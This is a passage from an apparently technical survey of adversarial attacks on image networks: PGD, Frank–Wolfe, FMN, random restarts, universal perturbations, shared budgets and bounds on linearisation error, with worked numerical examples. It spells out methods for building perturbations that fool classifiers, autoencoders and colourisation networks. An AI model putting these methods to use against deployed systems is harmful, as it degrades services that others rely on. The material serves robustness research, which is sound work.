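| Step | Iterative GNM, steps of 0.1 | PGD, steps of 0.3 | Frank–Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, 0.1), 0.39 | (0.3, 0.3), 0.29 | (0.4, 0.4), 0.30 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.2), 0.32 | (0.4, 0), 0.10 | (0.4, −0.13), 0.03 |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.1), 0.23 | (0.4, −0.3), −0.05 | (0.4, −0.27), −0.03 |
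| 4 | (0.4, 0), 0.10 | (0.4, −0.4), −0.10 | (0.4, −0.32), −0.06 |

All three rules start by mistakenly raising the second input. PGD recovers because its steps are long enough to cross the ball, and the projection keeps them within the budget. Frank–Wolfe recovers because each new average gives the earlier points less weight. The iterative GNM also reverses direction, but it has used up its budget by the time it returns to zero.

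Chen and colleagues expect Frank–Wolfe to give smaller perturbations than PGD. When expanded, the Frank–Wolfe update contains the term −γ_t η_t, which pulls the image back towards the original, while PGD tends to end on the surface of the ball. In the example, the pull makes no difference to the first input, which stays at 0.4 throughout because its gradient never changes sign.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the attack approaches a stationary point, where no other point in the ball improves the linearised objective. The point (0.4, 0), where the iterative GNM stopped, is not stationary, because the linearised margin could still fall by 0.2. At (0.4, −0.4) it can fall no further. The proof assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, which they acknowledge is not true of neural networks in general. A stationary point may also be far from the best point.

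Frank–Wolfe has the clearest advantage under the ℓ1 norm, where the best point of the ball changes a single input. After t steps from the original image, the perturbation changes at most t inputs. Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten steps against a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 and changed an average of 2.78 of the 3,072 values in each image. With a total budget of 64/255, these changes lowered the network's accuracy only from 94.37% to 92.08%. They also tried a version that stores the points it has averaged and can take weight away from the worst of them. This undoes a bad step more directly, but it brought no significant gain over the plain method.

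### Random starts

An attack that starts at the original image always follows the same path, which can miss whole regions of the ball. On the margin m(η) = 1 − η₁ − 2η₂², DeepFool missed two closer parts of the boundary, and signed gradient steps from zero miss them too. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7, these steps stop at (0.7, 0), where the margin is 0.3. Starting from (0, 0.1), PGD increases both inputs and reaches (0.7, 0.7), where the margin is −0.68.

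In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), each run of PGD starts at a uniformly random point of the ℓ∞ ball. The random start affects every later gradient and may remain part of the final perturbation.

The algorithm of Balda and colleagues instead adds a random offset to the current perturbation before each step and computes the gradient at the shifted point. It then discards the offset and adds the new step to the unshifted perturbation. In the example, a single GNM step with the offset (0, 0.1) uses the gradient (−1, −0.4) and also reaches (0.7, 0.7). They say the offset is mainly meant to produce more varied perturbations for adversarial training.

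Balda and colleagues describe PGD as a special case of their algorithm, with the training loss as the objective, an offset of size ε before the first step and none afterwards, but this is not exactly right. Suppose the loss rises at a constant rate with a single input, so that the best perturbation is ε. Their algorithm reaches ε whatever the offset, because it starts from zero and takes T steps of ε/T in the same direction. If PGD started at −ε and took the same steps, it would end at zero. PGD therefore needs steps that add up to at least 2ε to be sure of crossing the ball, and a projection to keep runs that start closer to ε inside it, while their algorithm has neither. The two attacks coincide only without randomness and with a step size of ε/T, when the projection has no effect.

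A random start can also make an attack worse. If the budget in the opening example is 0.6 instead of 0.4, a run from zero reaches (0.6, −0.6), where the margin is −0.64. A run from (−0.3, 0.55) ends in the opposite corner, (−0.6, 0.6), where the margin is 0.20 and every small move within the ball raises it. Attackers therefore run PGD from several starts and keep the best result. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, restarts help most against models trained for robustness.

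Mądry and colleagues examined how much the starting point matters on real networks. For each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the ball, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no other attack based only on gradients will find much better perturbations. They admit that their experiments cannot rule out isolated points with a much higher loss, which gradient steps would have trouble finding.

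### A classification of attacks

Balda and colleagues classify attacks by the quantity they linearise, whether they repeat the step, and whether they add randomness:

| Attack | Objective | Repeated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Cross-entropy | No | No |
| DeepFool | Gap to the class with the nearest linearised boundary | Yes | No |
| Basic iterative method | Cross-entropy | Yes | No |
| PGD | Cross-entropy | Yes | Yes |
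| Surrogate-model attack | Cross-entropy of another network | Yes | No |
| Targeted attack | Gap to the chosen class | Yes | Yes |
| Iterative GNM | Overall margin | Yes | Yes |

An attacker who does not know the target network's weights can use a surrogate-model attack. The attacker computes gradients on a different, known network and hopes that the resulting perturbation also fools the target.

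A targeted attack can also use the cross-entropy. Kurakin and colleagues picked the class that the network considered least likely and lowered the loss for that label. They did this because ImageNet has many similar classes, and an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another.

The classification makes it easy to see which combinations nobody has tried, but it leaves out how far each step goes. DeepFool steps to a linearised boundary without a fixed budget, while the other attacks have one. The basic iterative method and PGD also need a projection, which the framework's algorithm does not include. The attacks therefore share a linear subproblem but are not all special cases of a single algorithm.

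### The choice of objective

Repeating the step does not correct a poor choice of objective. In the earlier three-class example, GNM with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 targets class 2, the runner-up, and fails, although the same budget is enough to reach class 3. Since the logits are affine, the gradients never change, and class 2 remains the runner-up along the whole path. The iterative GNM therefore targets class 2 at every step and fails with any number of steps.

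The cross-entropy weights each rival class by its current probability, so these weights can change from step to step. After a step of 0.1, the perturbation is (−0.1, 0.1). The probability of class 3 has risen from 0.090 to 0.167, while that of class 2 has fallen from 0.245 to 0.221. The next gradient therefore gives more weight to class 3, and the attack eventually succeeds.

For problems with many classes, Balda and colleagues also test an objective that takes less computation, the score of the predicted class alone. If this score is a softmax probability, lowering it is the same as raising the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. The two gradients differ only by a negative factor, so the single-step version of this attack under the ℓ∞ norm is FGSM.

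A logit margin avoids the rounding problem that can stop attacks on the cross-entropy, but it still doubles if all the logits double. An attacker can remove this dependence on scale by dividing the margin by another difference of logits, such as the highest minus the third highest. In the three-class example, the gaps are 1 and 2, so the ratio is 1/2, and doubling the logits leaves it unchanged at 2/4.

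The ratio is negative exactly when the margin is, but lowering the ratio does not always lower the margin by much. In the example, the ratio's gradient is (−0.7, 1.15), so the attack moves to (0.3, −0.3). This lowers the ratio from 0.5 to 0.23, mostly because the gap to class 3 grows from 2 to 4.1, while the margin only falls from 1 to 0.94. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) is a loss of this kind. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) reports only marginal differences between DLR and the cross-entropy in an adaptive version of PGD on defended CIFAR networks.

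### Changing the budget between steps

An attacker who wants the smallest perturbation could run PGD repeatedly with different budgets. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduces Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), an attack that varies the budget within a single run by changing it before every step. FMN uses the difference between logits as its margin.

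Each round of FMN first sets the budget ε:

- If the attack has not yet found an adversarial example, ε becomes ‖η‖_p + m(η)/‖g‖_q, the size of the current perturbation plus the linearised distance to the boundary.
- If the current perturbation changes the label, ε shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ, and never exceeds the smallest successful norm so far.
- If an earlier perturbation succeeded but the current one does not, ε grows by a factor of 1 + γ.

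FMN then takes a step of length α against the gradient, projects the result onto the ball of size ε and clips the pixels to their valid range. The attack therefore alternates between the minimum-norm problem, which gives the linearised distance, and the fixed-budget problem, which gives the step within the ball.

The margin m(η) = 1 − η₁ − η₁η₂, on which DeepFool stopped at a length of 1, shows the effect. The true ℓ2 minimum is 0.818. With α fixed at 0.5 and γ at 0.1, FMN proceeds as follows:

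| Round | Budget | Perturbation | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | (0.500, 0) | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.947 | (0.922, 0.218) | −0.122 |
| 3 | 0.852 | (0.793, 0.312) | −0.041 |
| 4 | 0.767 | (0.695, 0.325) | 0.079 |
| 5 | 0.844 | (0.758, 0.371) | −0.039 |

The budget of 0.767 is below the true minimum, so round 4 must fail. By round 5 the perturbation is about 3% longer than the minimum. If α and γ stayed fixed, the budget would keep oscillating around the boundary, so Pintor and colleagues gradually reduce both. The attack then settles at a local optimum, which may not be the closest point on the boundary, as with DeepFool. *HO-FMN* (2024), a later version, starts with an unlimited budget so that the attack can explore freely in its early steps.

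### When PGD repeats itself

PGD normally uses a fixed step size, which can trap it in a loop. Suppose ε is 0.4 and each step is 0.1. The first input has reached its limit of 0.4, and the margin is lowest when the second input is 0.05. A step based on the sign of the gradient moves the second input from 0 to 0.1, and the next step moves it back to 0. The attack alternates between these two points for the rest of the run.

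Doldo and colleagues use such loops to stop the attack early. Each PGD step depends only on the current perturbation, so if the attack returns to an earlier perturbation, it must repeat everything that followed. The attack would already have stopped if any of those perturbations had changed the label, so further steps cannot change it either. Their program stores a short numerical fingerprint of every perturbation and ends the run when a fingerprint recurs. The argument fails for attacks with momentum or a changing step size, because their next step depends on more than the current perturbation.

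PGD with loop detection was tested on 12 models trained to resist attacks, with up to 1,000 steps per image. On one ImageNet model, ConvNeXt-L, ordinary PGD took 29.1 million steps and the version with loop detection took 2.7 million. Both gave a robust accuracy of 58.15%. In this count, both versions stopped as soon as an image was misclassified, so the whole saving came from the images they failed to attack. For these images, the median number of steps fell from 1,000 to 82. Successful attacks took a median of 3 steps.

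The saving was as high as 96% on some CIFAR models but below 2% on two CIFAR-100 models, where PGD rarely returned to an earlier point within 1,000 steps. Stopping early did not reduce accuracy even on those two models, and it added at most 2% to the running time.

A loop proves only that PGD will fail with this step size and this start. A smaller step might still reach the point between the two ends of the loop, and a different start might lead to another part of the ball. Doldo and colleagues used the saved steps for new random starts, with a total of 500 steps per image. Across seven CIFAR models, this lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points.

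## Vector outputs and shared perturbations, where convexity can be lost

Every attack described so far follows a single number, such as the margin or the training loss. Some networks return a whole vector whose entries all matter. An autoencoder compresses an image into fewer numbers and rebuilds the image from them, and a colourisation network adds colours to a greyscale photograph. Tasks of this kind, called regression, have no label to change. The attacker instead tries to move the output as far as possible from the correct output y:

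maximise ‖f(x + η) − y‖₂² subject to ‖η‖_p ≤ ε.

For an autoencoder, y is the input image itself. An attacker on a colourisation network usually does not know the true colours, so Balda and colleagues assume that the network is accurate and replace y with f(x), its output for the unaltered image. Linearising the network with its Jacobian J then gives

maximise ‖Jη‖₂² subject to ‖η‖_p ≤ ε.

### Maximising a convex function

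Maximising the squared length ‖Jη‖₂² over the norm ball is not a convex problem, even though the function and the ball are both convex, because a convex problem minimises a convex function. The squared length has its minimum at η = 0, but the attacker wants its largest value on the boundary of the ball, where it can have several local maxima of different heights.

A Jacobian with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show this. Let

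J = [2, 1; 2, −2],

and let the attacker have an ℓ∞ budget of 1. If one input stays fixed, the squared length is a convex function of the other, and its highest value lies at one end of the range. The best perturbation is therefore at a corner of the square, which leaves four sign patterns to check:

| Perturbation η | Output change Jη | Length |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 0) | 3 |
| (1, −1) | (1, 4) | 4.12 |
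| (−1, 1) | (−1, −4) | 4.12 |
| (−1, −1) | (−3, 0) | 3 |

The best solutions are (1, −1) and its negative. At (1, 1) the gradient of the squared length is (12, 6), so slightly lowering either input shortens the output change. A gradient-following attack that reaches (1, 1) therefore stays there, even though its output change is 27% shorter than the best one.

### Exact solutions for ℓ2 and ℓ1

Under the ℓ2 norm the problem is still not convex, but linear algebra solves it. Every matrix J has a set of perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, … of length 1, its right singular vectors, which it maps to perpendicular outputs. The lengths of these outputs are the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and for any perturbation

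‖Jη‖₂² = σ₁²(v₁·η)² + σ₂²(v₂·η)² + …

The matrix stretches v₁ the most, so the attacker puts the whole budget in that direction and chooses η = ±εv₁. The vector v₁ is the eigenvector of JᵀJ with the largest eigenvalue, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. In the example, JᵀJ = [8, −2; −2, 5] has eigenvalues 9 and 4, so the singular values of J are 3 and 2. The best perturbation of length 1 is (0.894, −0.447), which moves the output by (1.34, 2.68), a distance of 3.

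For the ℓ1 norm, write j_k for column k of the Jacobian, which is the output change caused by a unit change in input k. The total change is the sum of the terms η_k j_k, and by the triangle inequality its length is at most

|η₁|‖j₁‖₂ + |η₂|‖j₂‖₂ + … ≤ ε max ‖j_k‖₂.

The attacker reaches this limit by using the whole budget on the input with the longest column. In the example, the columns are (2, 2) and (1, −2), with lengths 2.83 and 2.24, so the solution is (1, 0) or its negative.

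In each of these cases η and −η do equally well. A real network lacks this symmetry, so an attacker can run the network on both altered inputs and keep the more damaging one. If y is available and differs from f(x), the squared error also contains the term 2(f(x) − y)·Jη, which breaks the tie. With f(x) − y = (0.5, 0) in the example, this term adds 1 for the perturbation (1, −1) and subtracts 1 for (−1, 1).

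### Why the ℓ∞ problem is hard

Checking every corner takes too long for an image. The 784 pixels of an MNIST digit leave 2^783 patterns, or about 5 × 10^235, even if the attacker skips the negative of each pattern already tried. Balda and colleagues note that the ℓ∞ problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

They relate it to MaxCut, in which one divides the points of a graph into two groups so that as many lines as possible run from one group to the other. To turn a graph into a Jacobian, take one input for each point and one output for each line. In the row for a line, put 1 for the point at one end, −1 for the point at the other end and 0 elsewhere. Now let η_i be 1 for points in one group and −1 for points in the other. An output changes by 2 or −2 if its line runs between the groups, and by 0 if it does not, so

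‖Jη‖₂² = 4 × (number of lines between the groups).

For a triangle, no division separates the ends of all three lines, and the highest squared length is 8. A linear network with these weights has this Jacobian, so an attack that was fast and exact on all networks would solve MaxCut.

The difficulty comes from summing the squared changes of many outputs. If the attacker cares only about the largest change in any single output, each row of J gives a separate linear problem that the scalar dual-norm formula solves, and the attacker keeps the solution that gives the largest change. In the example, the rows have ℓ1 norms of 3 and 4, so no output can change by more than 4. Balda Cañizares lists this version among the operator norms with a known formula.

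Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, can approximate the ℓ∞ answer. Balda and colleagues reject it for large inputs because its cost grows with the sixth power of their number, so that doubling the number of inputs multiplies the work by 64. They use a greedy rule instead:

1. Sort the columns of J from longest to shortest, and give the first input a positive sign.
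2. For each further input, take the dot product of its column with the signed sum of the columns before it.
3. Give the input the sign of that dot product, and add its signed column to the sum.

In the two-input example, the dot product of the columns is −2, so the rule gives (1, −1), the best answer. With two inputs it is always exact, but with three it can fail. For

J = [4, 1, 2; −1, 3, −2],

the rule chooses (1, 1, 1) and moves the output by (7, 0), a distance of 7. The signs (1, −1, 1) move it by (5, −6), a distance of 7.81. The rule fixed the second sign on the basis of a weak agreement between the first two columns, before the third column came into play.

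Balda and colleagues acknowledge that the rule does not guarantee the best answer. Its result does have a lower bound, though. Each new column increases the sum's squared length by at least the column's own squared length, so the final squared length is at least the total of the columns' squared lengths. Random signs produce exactly this total on average. In the three-input example, the total is 35, compared with 49 for the greedy rule and 61 for the best signs.

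### When the gradient is zero

An autoencoder for colour photographs of 680 by 480 pixels has 979,200 inputs and as many outputs, so its Jacobian has nearly a trillion entries. Balda and colleagues therefore also linearise the squared error itself. This turns the problem back into a convex one with a closed-form solution, and backpropagation finds the gradient without storing J:

∇‖f(x) − y‖₂² = 2Jᵀ(f(x) − y).

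If the attacker has replaced y with f(x), the squared error is zero at the original input. It cannot be negative, so the attacker starts at a minimum, where this gradient is zero.

A random offset η̃ moves the attacker off the bottom. The output there differs from f(x) by roughly Jη̃, so the gradient is approximately 2JᵀJη̃, and the ℓ∞ step becomes

η = ε sign(JᵀJη̃).

The result depends on the offset. In the two-input example, the offset (0.1, −0.05) leads to (1, −1), but (0.1, 0.1) leads to (1, 1), the lower peak. If the offset is drawn uniformly from the square, about two thirds of draws lead to one of the two best corners. The linear problem is convex at every offset, but the attacker has to choose among several such problems.

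After the first step, the perturbation has already moved the output, so an iterative attack no longer needs an offset to get a gradient. Balda and colleagues repeat the linear step this way, but not the squared-length method, because after one step the output differs from y and the term they dropped can no longer be ignored.

Under the ℓ2 norm, the power method also finds the leading singular vector, by repeatedly multiplying a vector by JᵀJ without storing J. In the example, each multiplication enlarges the part of the vector along v₁ ninefold and the part along v₂ only fourfold, so the direction soon approaches v₁. At least for ℓ2, this removes the storage problem that Balda and colleagues describe as the main drawback of the squared-length approach.

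### One pixel or one group of inputs

Balda and colleagues generalize the single-pixel attack on colour images to a group attack. The attacker divides the inputs into groups, which need not be pixels, and changes every input in one group by up to ε.

For a vector output, the method applies the greedy rule within each group, calculates the resulting ‖Jη‖₂, and keeps the group with the largest value. This search takes longer as the number of groups grows, but each group is small. The three inputs of a colour pixel have only eight sign patterns, four of which are negatives of the others, so an attacker could check them all and avoid the kind of error the greedy rule made in the three-input example.

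For the linearised squared error, the attacker picks the group with the largest sum of absolute gradient entries, as in the single-pixel attack on classifiers. To change several pixels, the attacker repeats this step with the full ε for each pixel, excluding pixels it has already changed.

### Tests on autoencoders and colourisation

Balda and colleagues tested the attacks on three networks: an MNIST autoencoder that compresses digits by 96%, a CIFAR-10 autoencoder that compresses photographs by 50%, and a colourisation network trained on STL-10, another collection of photographs. They measured the damage by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of the output, in decibels:

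PSNR = 10 log₁₀(highest possible pixel value² / mean squared error).

The paper's printed definition of PSNR leaves out the logarithm, although the plots use decibels. A lower PSNR means a worse output, and a 10 dB drop means the mean squared error has grown tenfold.

Each attack had a control with random noise of the same size. The ℓ2 control was a random direction scaled to length ε, and the ℓ∞ control was a random choice of ε or −ε for every input. For the pixel attacks, the random signs applied only to randomly chosen pixels.

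In one MNIST example, the autoencoder removed random noise correctly but failed on a perturbation from the greedy ℓ∞ method. On average, repeating the linear step made the attacks on this network stronger, but the squared-length method was competitive with these iterated attacks while linearising the network only once. This suggests that keeping the whole Jacobian can partly make up for not iterating.

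Iteration mattered far more for colourisation, where it lowered the output PSNR by more than 10 dB compared with one step of the same budget, making the mean squared error more than ten times as large. In one example, the original and altered greyscale images looked nearly identical, but the network coloured them very differently.

The CIFAR-10 autoencoder withstood changes to a single pixel. According to the text of Balda Cañizares's thesis, changing 100 pixels, just under a tenth of the image, did much more damage than random changes to the same number of pixels. The thesis's plot labels this larger attack as 10 pixels, so the number is uncertain.

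These averages show that the attacks do more harm than random noise, but they come from only 20 randomly selected images per dataset and one network per task, too few to rank the tasks reliably. PSNR and the share of changed labels also have no common scale, so comparing them cannot establish Balda and colleagues' view that autoencoders are more robust than classifiers. Balda Cañizares also tested YOLO, a network that draws boxes around objects and names them. Its loss, which covers both the boxes and the names, rose sharply on PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs after 5 or 10 linear steps.

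### One perturbation for many images

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single η that changes the labels of many different images. The simplest convex approach is to minimise the sum of the images' linearised margins, but their gradients can cancel. In a two-class linear classifier, the margin gradient is w for images in one class and −w for images in the other. If there are equal numbers of both, the gradients sum to zero and give no direction for η.

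Squared changes cannot cancel, because they are never negative. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, use this property on a hidden layer of the network. They take the layer's Jacobian J_i for each image i in a small batch and look for one perturbation that disturbs the layer on all of them:

maximise Σ_i ‖J_i η‖_s^s subject to ‖η‖_p = ε,

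where s is the exponent of the norm that measures the output change. Stacking the Jacobians on top of each other turns the sum into ‖Jη‖_s^s for one tall matrix J. With p = s = 2, the solution is the leading right singular vector of that matrix.

The two rows of the earlier two-input Jacobian can also represent two images with one hidden value each. The best ℓ∞ perturbation for the first image is (1, 1), which changes its hidden value by 3 but leaves the second image's value unchanged. The best shared perturbation is (1, −1), which reduces the change in the first value to 1 but increases the change in the second to 4.

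Khrulkov and Oseledets solve the general problem with an extended power method. Each round computes the gradient of the objective at the current perturbation, then moves to the point of the norm ball that has the largest inner product with that gradient. For ℓ∞, this point is ε times the sign of the gradient. Because a convex function never lies below its tangent, no round can lower the objective. The method can still stop at a lower peak, as it does in the example if it starts at (1, 1).

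If the batch contains one image and the training loss replaces the hidden layer, the Jacobian has a single row and the solution that raises the loss is the FGSM perturbation. Khrulkov and Oseledets state this case for p = 1, but FGSM's sign vector is the solution for p = ∞.

The full matrix for 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, would take roughly 30 terabytes to store. The power method uses only the products of J and Jᵀ with a vector, which standard software can compute without building the matrix.

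Khrulkov and Oseledets used 64 images to construct each perturbation, with p = ∞ and s = 10, and tested it on 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The budget was 10 brightness levels out of 255. The table gives the share of images whose label changed, using the best layer of each network:

| Network under attack | Perturbation from VGG-16 | From VGG-19 | From ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 52% | 60% | 39% |
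| VGG-19 | 48% | 60% | 38% |
| ResNet50 | 41% | 47% | 44% |

The VGG-19 perturbation worked better on the other two networks than the perturbations made for those networks. These figures include changed labels on images that the network had already misclassified, so they are not quite fooling ratios as defined in this field's tests on single images. Khrulkov and Oseledets also picked the best layers using results on the same 50,000 images, which makes the figures slightly optimistic.

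A perturbation that strongly disturbs a hidden layer does not necessarily change the label. In VGG-19, the layer that gave the 60% result had a singular value of 785, while a later layer with a singular value of 3,064 gave only 52%. Layers near the input generally worked better. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that these perturbations add edge-like patterns, which would interfere with edge detection in the first layers of many networks.

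The singular-vector method's main advantage is that it needs few images. It changed 56% of the labels on VGG-19 with 16 images, and approximately 60% with 32 images in about a minute. An earlier universal attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli's group changed roughly 20% with 128 images in about 10 minutes, and needed around 3,000 images to reach 60%.

### One budget for many images

An attacker can also share the budget among the images and keep a separate perturbation for each. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, limit the distance between the original distribution of images and the altered one. The Wasserstein distance is the lowest average cost of moving one distribution onto another. For N images with perturbations η_i, the budget takes the form

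((‖η₁‖_p^a + … + ‖η_N‖_p^a) / N)^(1/a) ≤ ε,

where the exponent a controls how unevenly the attacker may spend it. As a grows without limit, this becomes the usual rule that no image may change by more than ε.

After linearisation, the average loss is a linear function of all the perturbations together, and the budget defines a convex region. The problem is therefore convex again, and the attacker solves it in two stages. If image i receives a perturbation of size δ_i, the best direction raises its linearised loss by δ_i G_i, where G_i = ‖∇C_i‖_q is the dual norm of its loss gradient. The attacker then has to choose the sizes δ_i, which is the same fixed-budget problem with images in place of pixels. By Hölder's inequality, the solution is

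δ_i = ε (G_i / Υ)^(b−1), with Υ = ((G₁^b + … + G_N^b) / N)^(1/b),

where 1/a + 1/b = 1. The average loss rises by εΥ, plus an error that shrinks faster than ε.

Suppose two images have gradient norms of 1 and 7, and a = 2. Then b = 2 and Υ = 5, so the images receive perturbations of size 0.2ε and 1.4ε. The average linearised loss rises by 5ε, compared with 4ε if both perturbations have size ε. If a = ∞, then b = 1 and every image receives a perturbation of size ε. With the ℓ∞ norm for the pixels, this perturbation is the one used by FGSM, and repeating the step with a projection gives PGD.

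A steep loss does not mean that an image is a good place to spend the budget, because the network may already misclassify it. Bai and colleagues therefore change the difference of logits ratio (DLR) so that it is zero for misclassified images. They call this version ReDLR. On CIFAR-10 they compared the average accuracy of defended networks under shared budgets with a = 2 and under AutoAttack, a set of attacks by Croce and Hein that gives every image the same budget:

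| Pixel norm and ε | AutoAttack, equal budgets | Shared, cross-entropy | Shared, DLR | Shared, ReDLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| ℓ2, 1/2 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

Any set of perturbations that AutoAttack may use also satisfies the shared budget, so the best shared attack must be at least as strong as AutoAttack. The ℓ∞ attack on the cross-entropy was weaker, so it made poor use of the larger set of allowed perturbations. Only ReDLR lowered accuracy well below AutoAttack's figures under both norms.

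The shared budget that gives the stronger result also allows larger changes to individual images. For a = 2 and 10,000 images, it would even permit a perturbation of size 100ε on one image if the others stayed unchanged. A small ε therefore no longer ensures that every altered image looks the same to a person, which was the reason for the norm budget.

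## How far the linear approximation can be trusted

All of these attacks compute a perturbation for a linear approximation of the network and then apply it to the network itself, which is not linear. An attacker therefore needs to know how large the approximation error is at the perturbation size they use.

### A bound from the curvature

Take the gap m_l to one rival class and follow it along a straight line away from the input. Its slope changes along the way, and the second derivative measures how fast. Suppose this second derivative stays between −H and H at every point within reach and in every direction. After a distance s, the slope then differs from its starting value by at most Hs. Adding up these differences over the length of the perturbation gives

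|m_l(η) − (m_l(0) + g_l·η)| ≤ ½H‖η‖₂².

For example, let the gap be 1, the gradient's Euclidean norm 5 and H = 4. The linear formula gives a distance to the boundary of 1/5, or 0.200. A perturbation of length r can lower the true gap by at most 5r + 2r², which reaches 1 at r = 0.186, so no shorter perturbation closes the gap. A step straight against the gradient lowers the gap by at least 5r − 2r², which reaches 1 at r = 0.219, so a step of that length always closes the gap. The true distance to the boundary therefore lies between about 0.186 and 0.219, within 10% of the linear estimate.

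The quality of the estimate depends on the ratio Hm_l(0)/‖g_l‖₂², which is 0.16 here. When the ratio is small, the relative error of the linear distance is at most about half the ratio. If the gradient's norm were 2 instead of 5, the ratio would be 1 and the linear distance would be 0.5. The bound would then rule out only perturbations shorter than 0.366. It would give no upper limit, because 2r − 2r² never exceeds 0.5 and the margin is 1, so a step against the gradient might never reach the boundary.

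The bound depends on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, even if the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so moving each by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74, with an error of up to 1.5H. An ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5 has an error of at most 0.125H, about a twelfth as much. The linear approximation can therefore be further off in the usual ℓ∞ attacks than in the usual ℓ2 ones.

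Nobody can read H directly off a deep network. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured a related quantity, the curvature of the class boundary, around 50 CIFAR-10 images. The boundary curved more between an image and its adversarial example than between two ordinary test images. It also curved more in the directions that their attack found than in random ones, so someone who estimated H from random directions would underestimate it in the directions that matter to an attacker. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, and the training method affected curvature much more than the architecture or the accuracy did.

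### Inside one ReLU region and beyond it

If the scores are the raw outputs of a ReLU network, H is zero as long as no hidden unit switches between active and inactive. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that the inputs with the same pattern of active and inactive units form a convex polyhedron with at most one facet per hidden unit. The linear approximation is exact inside this polyhedron. The gradient jumps at a facet, so no finite H holds across it and the curvature bound no longer applies.

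A function of one input is enough to show the effect of a crossing. Let

m(η) = 1 − 2η + c max(0, η − 0.3).

The linear formula puts the boundary at 0.5, but at 0.3, where the gap is still 0.4, a unit switches on and changes the gap's slope by c. If c = −3, the gap falls faster and closes at 0.38. If c = 3, the gap starts to rise and never closes. In both cases the linear formula is exact up to 0.3, and its error then grows in proportion to the distance past that point.

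A deep network has many boundaries where its gradient jumps, though most of the jumps may be small. A lemma in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) bounds the combined effect of these jumps. It holds for any continuous function that is differentiable almost everywhere, including functions with kinks. If the gradient within one step length of the starting point never differs from its starting value by more than 20% of its starting length, then a step along the gradient that would lower the gap by 1 under the linear approximation lowers it by between 0.8 and 1.2.

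An attacker can also look for the walls directly. Inside the current region, the value entering each hidden unit is a linear function of the image, so the distance from the image to that unit's wall is the absolute value of this function divided by the dual norm of its gradient. If the class boundary is closer than the nearest wall, the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is exact. For other cases, *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) proposes switching the state of the unit at the nearest wall, recomputing the linear function and the walls, and searching the new region. In the example with c = −3, the new function is 1.9 − 5η, which gives the correct distance of 0.38.

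That method stops after at most five neighbouring regions. A network has far too many regions to search them all, so *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (2018) solves the convex problem in a small number of them, which it picks by combining random exploration with local search.

Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020) found in *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* that the boundaries between linear regions tend to move away from the training images as training proceeds, which makes the linear approximation more reliable for very small perturbations. They also found that a sphere around a training image tends to contain more regions than a sphere around an arbitrary point, so a larger perturbation may still cross many boundaries.

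### An estimate and a guarantee

The margin divided by the norm of its gradient only estimates the distance to an error, but Hein and Andriushchenko prove a lower bound that cannot be too high. The change in the gap between x and x + η is the inner product of η with the gradient, averaged along the line between the two points. By Hölder's inequality, this change is at most ‖η‖_p times the average dual norm of the gradient on that line. A perturbation that closes the gap to class l must therefore satisfy

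‖η‖_p ≥ m_l(0) / (average of ‖∇m_l‖_q along the line).

Nobody knows in advance which line an attacker will take, so Hein and Andriushchenko replace the average with the largest value in a ball of radius R around x. The guarantee cannot extend beyond the ball, which gives

α(R) = min(R, min over l ≠ k of m_l(0) / max ‖∇m_l‖_q),

where the maximum runs over the ball. A small ball keeps the gradient term low but caps the guarantee at R, and a large one does the reverse. The best R is the one with the highest α(R).

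In the example with a gap of 1, a gradient norm of 5 and H = 4, the gradient norm in a ball of radius R is at most 5 + 4R. The best radius is 0.175, which is also the guaranteed distance. This is slightly below the 0.186 from the curvature bound because the theorem applies the largest gradient norm in the ball to the whole path.

The theorem improves most on the plain estimate when the scores are probabilities. In the earlier two-class case with a probability of 0.99, the plain ratio was nearly eleven times the true distance. The theorem accounts for the softmax function's steeper slope near the boundary and guarantees about 70% of the true distance.

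The difficulty is finding the largest gradient in the ball. Hein and Andriushchenko derive upper bounds on it for kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, and they note that the computation grows rapidly with the number of layers. Their bounds are up to eight times smaller than bounds that hold for all inputs. The theorem also requires differentiable scores, so they use a smooth version of ReLU.

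*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) extends the guarantee to any scores that change at a limited rate, including those of ReLU networks, with the earlier theorem as a special case. In practice, it estimates the largest gradient from samples using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, so the resulting number is again an estimate and does not carry the theorem's guarantee.

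### The dispute over the linear explanation

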